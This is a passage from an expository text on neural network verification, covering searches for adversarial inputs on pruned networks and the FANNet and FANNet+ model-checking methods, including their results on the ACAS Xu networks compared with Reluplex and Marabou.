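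A pruned network can help find counterexamples even without an error bound. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) searches the pruned network for adversarial inputs to the original. This was faster than searching the original in most instances, and the share of instances where it was faster grew as pruning increased to 90 percent. The pruned network did not have to be a good classifier, because running the original on an input is enough to confirm an attack. But if the search finds no adversarial input, the original may still have one.

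### Fewer states in a model checker

Model checkers represent a system as states with transitions between them, and they have a problem similar to path explosion, called state-space explosion. *FANNet* (2019) used the model checker nuXmv to test how much input noise a small network tolerates. It created a separate state for every combination of noise values and output class. Four noisy inputs with 21 noise levels each and two output classes produce 2 × 21⁴ + 1 = 388,963 states and about 150 billion transitions.

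*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) reduces this to three states with FANNet+, a new version of FANNet. FANNet+ makes the noise symbolic and merges all states with the same class, which leaves a start state and one state per class. For a network with 622 parameters that predicts heart disease, this cut the time from more than 24 hours to about 15 seconds. The largest speed-up in the paper's tests was about 8,000 times. The method does not change the network, so it also works for networks already in use. But as with merged paths, the solver still has to separate the cases.

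On the much larger ACAS Xu networks, FANNet+ had to simplify the task further by fixing some inputs at randomly chosen values and leaving the others symbolic. It can find violations this way but cannot prove a property, because it never checks most values of the fixed inputs. Within two hours per network, it found violations of property 2 in 34 of the 45 networks, compared with 40 for Reluplex. For property 1, it timed out on all 45.

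For one network, FANNet+ reported a violation of property 4, which Reluplex and Marabou had both found to hold. Naseer and colleagues confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's Python interface. Either both solvers were wrong about this network, or the tools were not checking exactly the same property.
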